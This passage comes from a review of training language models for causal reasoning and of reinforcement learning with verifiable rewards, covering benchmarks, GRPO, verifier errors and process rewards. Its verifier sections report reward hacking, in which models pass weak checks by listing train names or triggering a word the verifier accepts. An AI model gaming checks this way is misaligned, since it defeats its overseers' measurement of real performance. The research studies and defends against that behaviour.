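The epistemic regret, R_ep, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outcomes that the agent's causal model predicts after an intervention and the actual distribution. It is zero when the two match and grows as they become more different. L_con penalises inconsistencies in the causal model, and λ and μ are weights.

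In Chang's example, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time because the red shelves stand near a busy loading dock. An agent that attributes the falls to the colour will predict them correctly as long as the shelves stay there, so its task loss does not correct the error. If it puts a package on a red shelf far from the dock, it predicts a 70% chance of a fall when the true chance is 10%, and its epistemic regret is about 1.03. Chang proves that the total loss stays above zero while the agent's causal model is wrong about some intervention. In practice, though, the agent has to carry out the intervention that exposes the error, and it would record no regret if it never moved a package away from the dock.

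The experiments did not train anything with this loss. In Chang's system, the language model's parameters stay frozen, and corrections accumulate in a separate causal graph and a list of common reasoning errors, which a program inserts into the prompt. The experiments used a simpler version with only text and no actions. Chang gave several models 1,360 scenarios, each with a correlation and a causal claim that the correlation did not justify. When a model wrongly accepted the claim, Chang either asked whether it was sure or told it that its evaluation was incorrect and supplied a critique from the benchmark's answer key, naming a fault such as selection bias.

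| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | too few errors | too few errors |

(The list of model versions gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

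The low error rates are hard to interpret because the right answer to every scenario is "no". A model that rejected all causal claims would score 100%, so Claude's result could reflect good causal judgement, general caution or both. The large gains from the critique are also hard to interpret, because telling a model that its "yes" was wrong reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, whatever the critique says about causes. A fair comparison would tell the model only that it was wrong. Chang describes a check on whether the critiques also overturn correct answers, but reports no result for it.

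Some answers in the key are also doubtful. In one scenario that every model got "wrong", merchants cut their grain shipments after a price cap and shortages followed. The key marks the claim that the cap caused the shortages as false, but its explanation describes how the cap caused them. Chang flags this case and two others for review. The experiment shows that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 often changed their answers in response to a specific critique from outside. It did not test whether the proposed loss is useful.

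### Teaching causal rules by example

A program that builds a structural causal model can work out the correct answer to any question about it, at all three of Pearl's levels. Training an AI model on problems generated this way provides the correct answers about interventions that, according to step 2 of the argument, were missing. However, the problem usually includes the causal structure, so the AI model has to apply the rules of causal reasoning correctly but doesn't have to discover what causes what.

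The first large sets of such problems were benchmarks. CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023), which Gui and Ji used to test CAPT, presents its causal models as short stories, and GPT-4 scored 64% on it. Language models have improved since. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 71.2% for an open model with only 4 billion parameters, before any causal training. They also checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found faults in eight, such as missing information.

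Each problem in Corr2Cause, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, lists which variables correlate and under what conditions, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models scored close to chance. Fine-tuning raised the scores considerably, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. So the fine-tuned models were relying at least partly on the wording of the problems rather than on the rules of inference.

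Vashishtha and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, tried to teach a model one rule at a time. They trained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch so that it could not have learned the rule from other data. Under the rule of transitivity, for example, if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Each training example for this rule contained a set of causal links, a question about whether one variable caused another, and the answer. The links formed short chains of three to six variables, some with arrows reversed at random. The trained model also did well on longer chains, chains with their links in a different order, and graphs with branches.

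This is good evidence that the model was not just reciting, because it had never seen graphs of those shapes. But transitivity is not specific to causes ("taller than" is also transitive), and a model can apply it by tracing arrows without representing what an intervention is. Vashishtha and colleagues got similar results with d-separation, a rule closer to causal inference that determines from a graph whether two variables are independent once the values of others are known. Fine-tuning a much larger language model on the same kind of data also raised its score on Corr2Cause.

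### CausalFlip: similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark designed so that models do badly if they match new questions to similar ones from training. The questions come in pairs that involve the same three events and have opposite answers. One pair asks whether a rise in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will get the test question wrong.

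To stop a model from simply learning that one type of question always has the answer "no", the benchmark includes events with a different structure. Typing practice improves typing speed, for example, and the week of the city budget affects neither. The answers then reverse:

| Structure | Does X cause Y during Z? | Does Z cause both X and Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Z is a common cause | No | Yes |
| X causes Y, and Z is irrelevant | Yes | No |

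Two other sets of questions do the same for causal chains and for events with two independent causes. The questions don't state the structure, so a model has to know or guess it from the events.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters. Answer-only training used just the question and "yes" or "no". Written reasoning added a sentence about the causal structure before the answer. The third method, which they call implicit causal reasoning, was meant to internalise that sentence. It began with the same examples, then gradually stopped training the model to produce the reasoning, starting from the first token. With s₁ to s_L as the reasoning tokens, x as the question and y as the answer, the loss at training step t is

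−[ Σ_{k > r(t)} log P(s_k | x, s_1, …, s_{k−1}) + log P(y | x, s) ]

where r(t), the number of reasoning tokens left out of the loss, rises during training.

| Method | Common cause | Chain | Two causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Internalised reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

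Answer-only training seems to have taught the model very little, rather than teaching it a shortcut. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to reliance on similar wording, but a model that copied answers from similar training questions would score well below 50%, and training barely changed accuracy. One likely reason the model learned so little is that the answer depends on both the type of question and the structure, and neither predicts it alone. The reasoning sentence also gives the model more information than "yes" or "no", because it names the structure.

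The researchers then inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 percentage points with written reasoning and 9.2 points with internalised reasoning. The researchers take the smaller drop as a sign of better grounding in causal structure, but the position of the passage could explain it more simply. The internalising method stops training on the earliest tokens first, so it discards the irrelevant passage before any of the reasoning. Inserting a passage only at test time, or at the end of the reasoning, would make the comparison fairer.

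It is also unclear how much reasoning the model internalised. The earlier steps stay in its input during training even after they no longer count toward the loss, and the trained model still writes reasoning before it answers a test question.

### UniCo and CauSim: wider and larger sets of problems

Dai and colleagues built UniCo, a generator that covers 18 types of question, six at each of Pearl's three levels. Its causal graphs have 3 to 10 variables, and each question can appear as symbols, as a Python program or as a story. They fine-tuned three small models on 66,603 problems, using correct solutions written by larger models.

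While building the generator, Dai and colleagues found a shortcut in the problems. When X and Y have no common cause, P(Y given do(X)) equals P(Y given X), so a model can ignore the "do" and still be right. With random sampling, 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions could be solved with a lower-level calculation like this. Before training, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 29.3% of those questions and 17.1% of the others. Dai and colleagues reduced the share to 37.9% by discarding some of the questions with the shortcut. Training on the unfiltered mix instead lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the shortcut did less damage than one might expect from how often it appeared.

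| Model | UniCo test, before | After | Seven outside benchmarks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 53.0% | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.4% | 38.2% | 56.8% | 62.0% |

The outside benchmarks include CLadder, where Qwen3-4B rose from 71.2% to 79.0%, and Corr2Cause, where it rose from 32.3% to 47.7%. Variety in the training data appears to matter. The same model trained on another dataset, derived from CLadder, did better on CLadder, at 82.0%, but dropped from 59.3% to 32.4% on a benchmark of counterfactual questions about programs. In a separate experiment with 5,000 training examples, models trained on just one form of problem (symbols, code or stories) gained 20.4 points on that form and 7.6 points on the other two.

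Much of what the models learned was probably how to carry out long probability calculations. Questions at the association level, which need no causal reasoning, improved about as much as those on interventions. Qwen3-4B gained 27 points on conditional probabilities and 30 on the average effect of a treatment. Other gains are harder to explain this way. The model rose from 38.2% to 84.0% on questions about whether adjusting for certain variables would remove the effect of common causes. These questions require a judgement about the graph but no arithmetic. Dai and colleagues also report that the models' written reasoning became more faithful, meaning more consistent with their answers, on medical, legal and tabular problems.

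In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) generated causal models as programs, adding one variable at a time. They gave the variables meaningless four-letter names so that a language model could not rely on prior knowledge of them. The language model also had to give the values of all the variables a question covered, which made lucky guesses less likely. The researchers had a language model with 3 billion parameters write solutions and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, moving from small causal models to larger ones.

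The model's accuracy on new problems with meaningless names rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to the 44.7% scored by GPT-5.5, a far more capable model. On programs about medicine, which it had not trained on, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%. About half the gain carried over when the subject changed. Astorga and colleagues caution that a model may generalise in these tests without having learned rules that hold everywhere.

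### RLCausal: reinforcement learning against imitation

These studies trained models to imitate either given answers or correct solutions. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same set of problems, called RLCausal. Each problem gives ten binary variables, the causal arrows between them and all the conditional probabilities. The model must then find the distribution of one variable after observing another (association), after setting another (intervention), or after observing one variable and imagining that another had been set (counterfactual).

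Because each problem describes the causal model completely, the three levels now require the same knowledge but different calculations. Intervention questions are easier than association questions here because setting a variable cuts it off from its causes, whereas observing it requires updating the probabilities of those causes.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 8,000 problems from one level at a time. In RLVR, the model wrote out its reasoning and earned 80% of the reward for an accurate answer and 20% for correct formatting. In the main SFT comparison, it learned to answer without writing out any reasoning. The test used new causal models, and the main results include only questions where the observation or intervention noticeably changed the answer. This filter lowered the largest RLVR model's score on counterfactual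 questions from 73.3% to 16.4%, so most of its correct answers were on questions where it could ignore the hypothetical change.

| Size | Method | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Reasoning, before fine-tuning | 16.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| | RLVR | 50.0% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| | SFT on answers | 56.4% | 36.0% | 10.7% |
| 7B | Reasoning, before fine-tuning | 51.0% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
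| | RLVR | 90.4% | 57.4% | 13.6% |
| | SFT on answers | 58.2% | 40.4% | 15.3% |
| 32B | Reasoning, before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 58.7% | 11.0% |
| | RLVR | 97.4% | 78.0% | 16.4% |
| | SFT on answers | 69.8% | 48.0% | 18.1% |

RLVR clearly outperformed SFT on intervention and association questions with the two larger models. SFT did better on every type of question with the smallest model, and slightly better on counterfactual questions at every size. RLVR's advantage was greatest on problems that needed several steps. At 7 billion parameters, models trained with either method solved over 99% of intervention questions with one or two relevant variables. With three or four, the RLVR model solved 91.6% and the SFT model 13.1%.

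The 3-billion-parameter model failed because it rarely reasoned correctly before training. It usually attempted the calculation but seldom reached the right answer, so its attempts were seldom rewarded. After RLVR it mostly stopped calculating. The share of sampled solutions with no explicit calculation rose from 36% to 80% on intervention questions and from 19% to 83% on association questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model stopped because calculating was almost never rewarded. Its 50% accuracy on intervention questions came mainly from the easiest problems, and it solved only 5% of the largest.

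In the larger models, RLVR seems to have improved the reasoning itself. Lu and colleagues had another language model, o4-mini, check the derivations for mistakes, such as treating an intervention as an observation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of intervention solutions with such a mistake fell from 40% to 16%. These figures are approximate because they come from 80 solutions per level, and o4-mini agreed with a human check in 25 of 30 cases.

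The transfer results cast doubt on whether the models learned about interventions specifically. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on intervention questions after RLVR on association questions alone, compared with 90.4% after training on interventions. It must already have been able to interpret "set" roughly correctly, and training mostly improved the calculations that both kinds of question share.

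Every method failed on counterfactual questions. The standard solution is to build two linked copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for the imagined change, but the researchers found no attempts to do this. Explaining the procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model scored 99% even before training on much simpler counterfactuals from CLadder, which had three or four variables and involved no chance. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from combining a counterfactual with a long probability calculation.

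The main comparison is not quite fair to SFT, because RLVR let the model reason and SFT did not. To address this, Lu and colleagues also had the untrained 7-billion-parameter model attempt each training problem 32 times, then fine-tuned it on the solutions with correct answers.

| 7B model | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 58.2% | 40.4% | 15.3% |
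| SFT on its own correct reasoning | 75.8% | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| RLVR | 90.4% | 57.4% | 13.6% |

Training on reasoning accounts for just over half of RLVR's lead on intervention questions and none of its lead on association questions. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to RLVR's training on fresh attempts from the model as it improves. That is plausible, especially for hard problems, because the untrained model seldom solved them and so the fixed set contained few examples of them. But RLVR also had far more data, about 1.9 million attempts against 256,000, before discarding the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reinforcement from that of more and harder examples. It also doesn't include SFT on solutions from a stronger model, the kind of training that worked well for UniCo.

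## Rewarding correct final answers

Because RLVR checks only the final answer, a model can discover methods that no training example contained, but it can also discover shortcuts.

### From eight attempts to one update

The update rule behind most open reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
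2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A program turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive advantages more likely, and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely.

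With r_i as the reward for attempt i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the model than a common one.

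When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. Suppose that, on the baker problem, one of the two correct attempts uses the quantities and the other relies on the word "left". Both have an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the intended rule. An attempt whose only error is in the last subtraction has an advantage of −0.58 on every token, including those in the correct steps. The reward also doesn't require the written steps to contribute to the answer, which *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested directly.

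GRPO also limits how far a single batch of attempts can move the model. Let q be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Training raises the average, over all tokens, of

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" means that values of q outside the range count as its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10 stops adding to the objective once its probability passes 0.12. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

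If all eight attempts are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts would get all eight wrong 92% of the time.

### When the verifier is wrong

RLVR raises the chance that an answer passes the check, which equals the chance that it is correct only if the check is sound. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, and that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. By that standard, the verifier in the baker example makes an error every time it accepts the "left" shortcut.

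If a verifier randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, the average reward is 1 − b for right answers and a for wrong ones. The difference, J = 1 − a − b, determines how strongly training favours right answers. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has J = 0.85, so learning is slower but still favours right answers.

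Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced one Qwen model's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept any answer containing a particular word, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Exploiting a weak check in this way is called reward hacking. The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends more on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

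### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied reward hacking that looks very much like a shortcut. Their tasks describe some trains and their cars, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a minimal logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. A tiny version might have two trains:

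- train0 has a red car and is eastbound.
- train1 has a blue car and is westbound.

A suitable answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can answer "train0 is eastbound", which labels both trains correctly without giving a reason. Some models listed the eastbound trains this way, and others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or car2_1, or …", where each name belongs to only one car.

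A verifier that only compares labels accepts all of these answers. Helff and colleagues therefore checked each answer twice, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. The first check used the original names. For the second, a program renamed every train and car, for example from train0 to t1, without changing their colours or other properties. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but "train0 is eastbound" fails because no train is called train0 any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

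Each model received 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows the number of shortcuts in each tier and how often, in the hardest tier, models found a rule that still held after renaming.

| Model | RLVR | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Valid rules, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
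| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Three Ministral 3 models | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–7% |
| Five other OpenAI models | presumed not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

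Shortcuts were much more common on harder tasks. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect that model, but GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern.

GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (the tiers in the table add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding ways past the verifier. Most of it seems to have been useful, though, since the model also found valid rules for about 250 more tasks at high effort than at low.

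The comparison between models is weaker evidence about RLVR. No model trained without it took a shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with it, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the others. Difficulty alone cannot explain the shortcuts, since Olmo 3 32B failed nearly all the hard tasks without listing trains. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 shortcuts. That fits the idea that more optimisation uncovers more exploits, but 13 in 1,000 is limited evidence for it.

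The controlled experiment is more convincing. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, with only the verifier differing between them. One copy earned its reward from the check on the original names, and the other from the check after renaming. They scored both copies on both checks throughout training, with a maximum reward of 10.

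With the original-names check, the rewarded score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. After that, the rewarded score kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero. The model, tasks and update rule were the same with both checks, so the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts in this experiment.

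The renaming check relies on the same assumption as CAPT, but it is a more direct test because the model sees the original names and has to produce an answer that doesn't depend on them. It still catches only one kind of shortcut. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours, lengths and loads, join the descriptions with "or", and pass both checks without finding the pattern.

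Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single type of task and trained only a small model. They also had no access to the reasoning of the OpenAI models, so they can't tell whether those models listed trains deliberately. Not all weak verifiers do this much damage. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, leaky software tests inflated a model's training reward by about 8 points but left its accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged.

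### Does reward generalise better than imitation?

Even with a perfect verifier, it is unclear what a model learns from being rewarded for correct answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave a well-known answer in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards, and on a navigation task. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. The navigation task switched from compass directions to "left" and "right" for the test.

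The table shows performance under the changed rules. All models started from the same checkpoint, which had already gone through some SFT, and the two methods used the same amount of compute.

| Task | Start | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text (per step) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
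| Navigation, as images (per step) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The damage from SFT is much larger than the benefit of reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that SFT overwrote the model's ability to follow the stated rule, while reinforcement learning mostly left that ability intact. In training, a model could ignore the sentence about face cards, always count a king as 10, and still earn every reward, so the objective did not favour reading the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does.

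Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed without some SFT beforehand, because the original model's rambling answers could not be scored. It also failed when it started from a model that had had too much SFT, which kept applying the training rule. The gains also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. With ten rounds of checking, reinforcement learning added 6 points under the new card rules, but with one round it added only half a point.

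Later work attributes much of the difference to the SFT data. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which SFT on reasoning with varied prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. The survey concludes that poor results from SFT may reflect bad training conditions more than an inherent weakness.

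The RLCausal experiment left open whether RLVR does better because it uses far more attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. SFT generalised much better when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used. Matching the total number of attempts closed the gap, and a careful mix of data sources put SFT ahead. These results come only from Qwen models, but they make it hard to argue that imitation inherently memorises. One practical advantage of RLVR is that it generates a large and changing supply of solutions during training.

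### New abilities, or better use of old ones

A model's accuracy on a single attempt, called pass@1, can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it now solves familiar ones more reliably. To separate these, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then for one problem

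pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises A's success rate to 90% and reduces B's to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one or a few attempts, but the models they were trained from overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after it. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while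 pass@256 steadily fell.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Results were similar in programming, which is harder to pass by luck. Making the RLVR model's output more random did not close the gap with the original model.

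Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. They found that the original model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's solutions, though they checked this on only two competition problems. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k they tested, probably because the stronger model's solutions can contain steps that the smaller model would rarely write.

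GRPO's arithmetic suggests why RLVR might stay within these limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no signal from problems on which all its attempts fail, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure to make such problems learnable, and that a curriculum can then extend what the model solves. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would help. ProRL, a 2025 project, argued that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

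How much a model already knows before RLVR affects how much it gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same RLVR training to snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its pretraining, using newly generated arithmetic problems. The training raised an early snapshot's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. A much later snapshot started at just 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points.

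A gain that large could still come from existing abilities. If the later snapshot had a 2.5% chance on every problem, its pass@256 would already have been above 99% before RLVR. Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain came from existing abilities. Yue and colleagues' experiments don't establish a permanent limit either. They used models of up to 32 billion parameters and open training recipes from 2025, and developers have trained much larger models since.

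If RLVR mostly selects among approaches that a model already uses, it can favour the intended rule over a shortcut only when some attempts follow that rule and score higher. A model that always subtracts when a problem contains "left" would get the reworded baker problem wrong in all eight attempts, so GRPO would not correct it.

### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR can bring out existing abilities, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with useless or wrong rewards, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

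| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Much of the gain coincided with a change in how the model wrote its answers. This model often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to around 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked an equally useful habit, usually gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

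Researchers disagree about how random rewards could have this effect. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability is already 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, whereas one at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this and argues that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

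*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination: the model had seen the test problems during its earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Shao and colleagues themselves found a similar pattern on a 2025 competition written after the models' training data ended, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points and correct rewards did clearly better.

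Contamination is probably not the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains on their newly generated problems. With random rewards, one OLMo snapshot that started at 13.5% gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. But four of those runs accounted for most of the gain, and the average change across twelve snapshots from the same stage of training ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Picking out the successful runs would require correct answers, which the method does not use.

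In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither version gave the model any mathematics to practise on, so the successful runs must have drawn on what it could already do. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

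A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about the structure of the problems from the reward. This affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. They recommend comparing any proposed reward with a random one, on more than one model family and on problems newer than the models' training data.

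## Rewarding the steps and making the answer depend on them

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, whether the step it belongs to is right or wrong. A process reward depends on the steps themselves, so it can give right and wrong steps different credit. But a model could still write correct steps that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers have also proposed rewarding a model when its answer depends on the reasoning before it.

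### Where step labels come from

A process reward needs something to judge each step, usually a second language model called a process reward model. To train one, developers need solutions with a label on each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step per line, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress). For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. The OpenAI team mostly chose solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the scorer had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The final dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

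*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a current version of the training objective, in which the scorer learns to locate the first wrong step. Let c_t be the scorer's probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. If the first mistake is in step j, training maximises

log P(first mistake at j) = log c_1 + … + log c_{j−1} + log(1 − c_j)

Suppose the scorer gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, and the first mistake is in the third step. The scorer has then given the correct location of the mistake a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65.

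Human labels are expensive, so many later projects generate labels automatically. In a common method described in *MM-PRM* (2025), a model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used eight continuations per step in one of its comparisons, and notes that training on these labels amounts to training a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer.

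A step's chance of leading to the right answer doesn't always reflect whether the step is correct. In the baker problem, the step "it says 'left', so subtract" could lead to 29 in all eight continuations and earn a perfect label. A sound first step on a problem too hard for the model to finish would get zero. These labels come from final answers, so they can miss the same shortcuts that an outcome reward misses.

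### From ranking solutions to training on them

Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to pick one of up to 1,860 solutions the model wrote for each problem, rather than as a reward. A solution's score was the product of its step probabilities, so five steps at 0.95 each scored 0.77, and lowering one of them to 0.1 cut the score to 0.08. The chosen solutions were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On science and mathematics exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 solutions per question, the step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

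Those two scorers had different training data, so the team made a fairer comparison by training smaller scorers on identical solutions, with the large scorer supplying the labels instead of people. Step labels again produced better scorers. An earlier study of school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of label, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study having fewer step labels.

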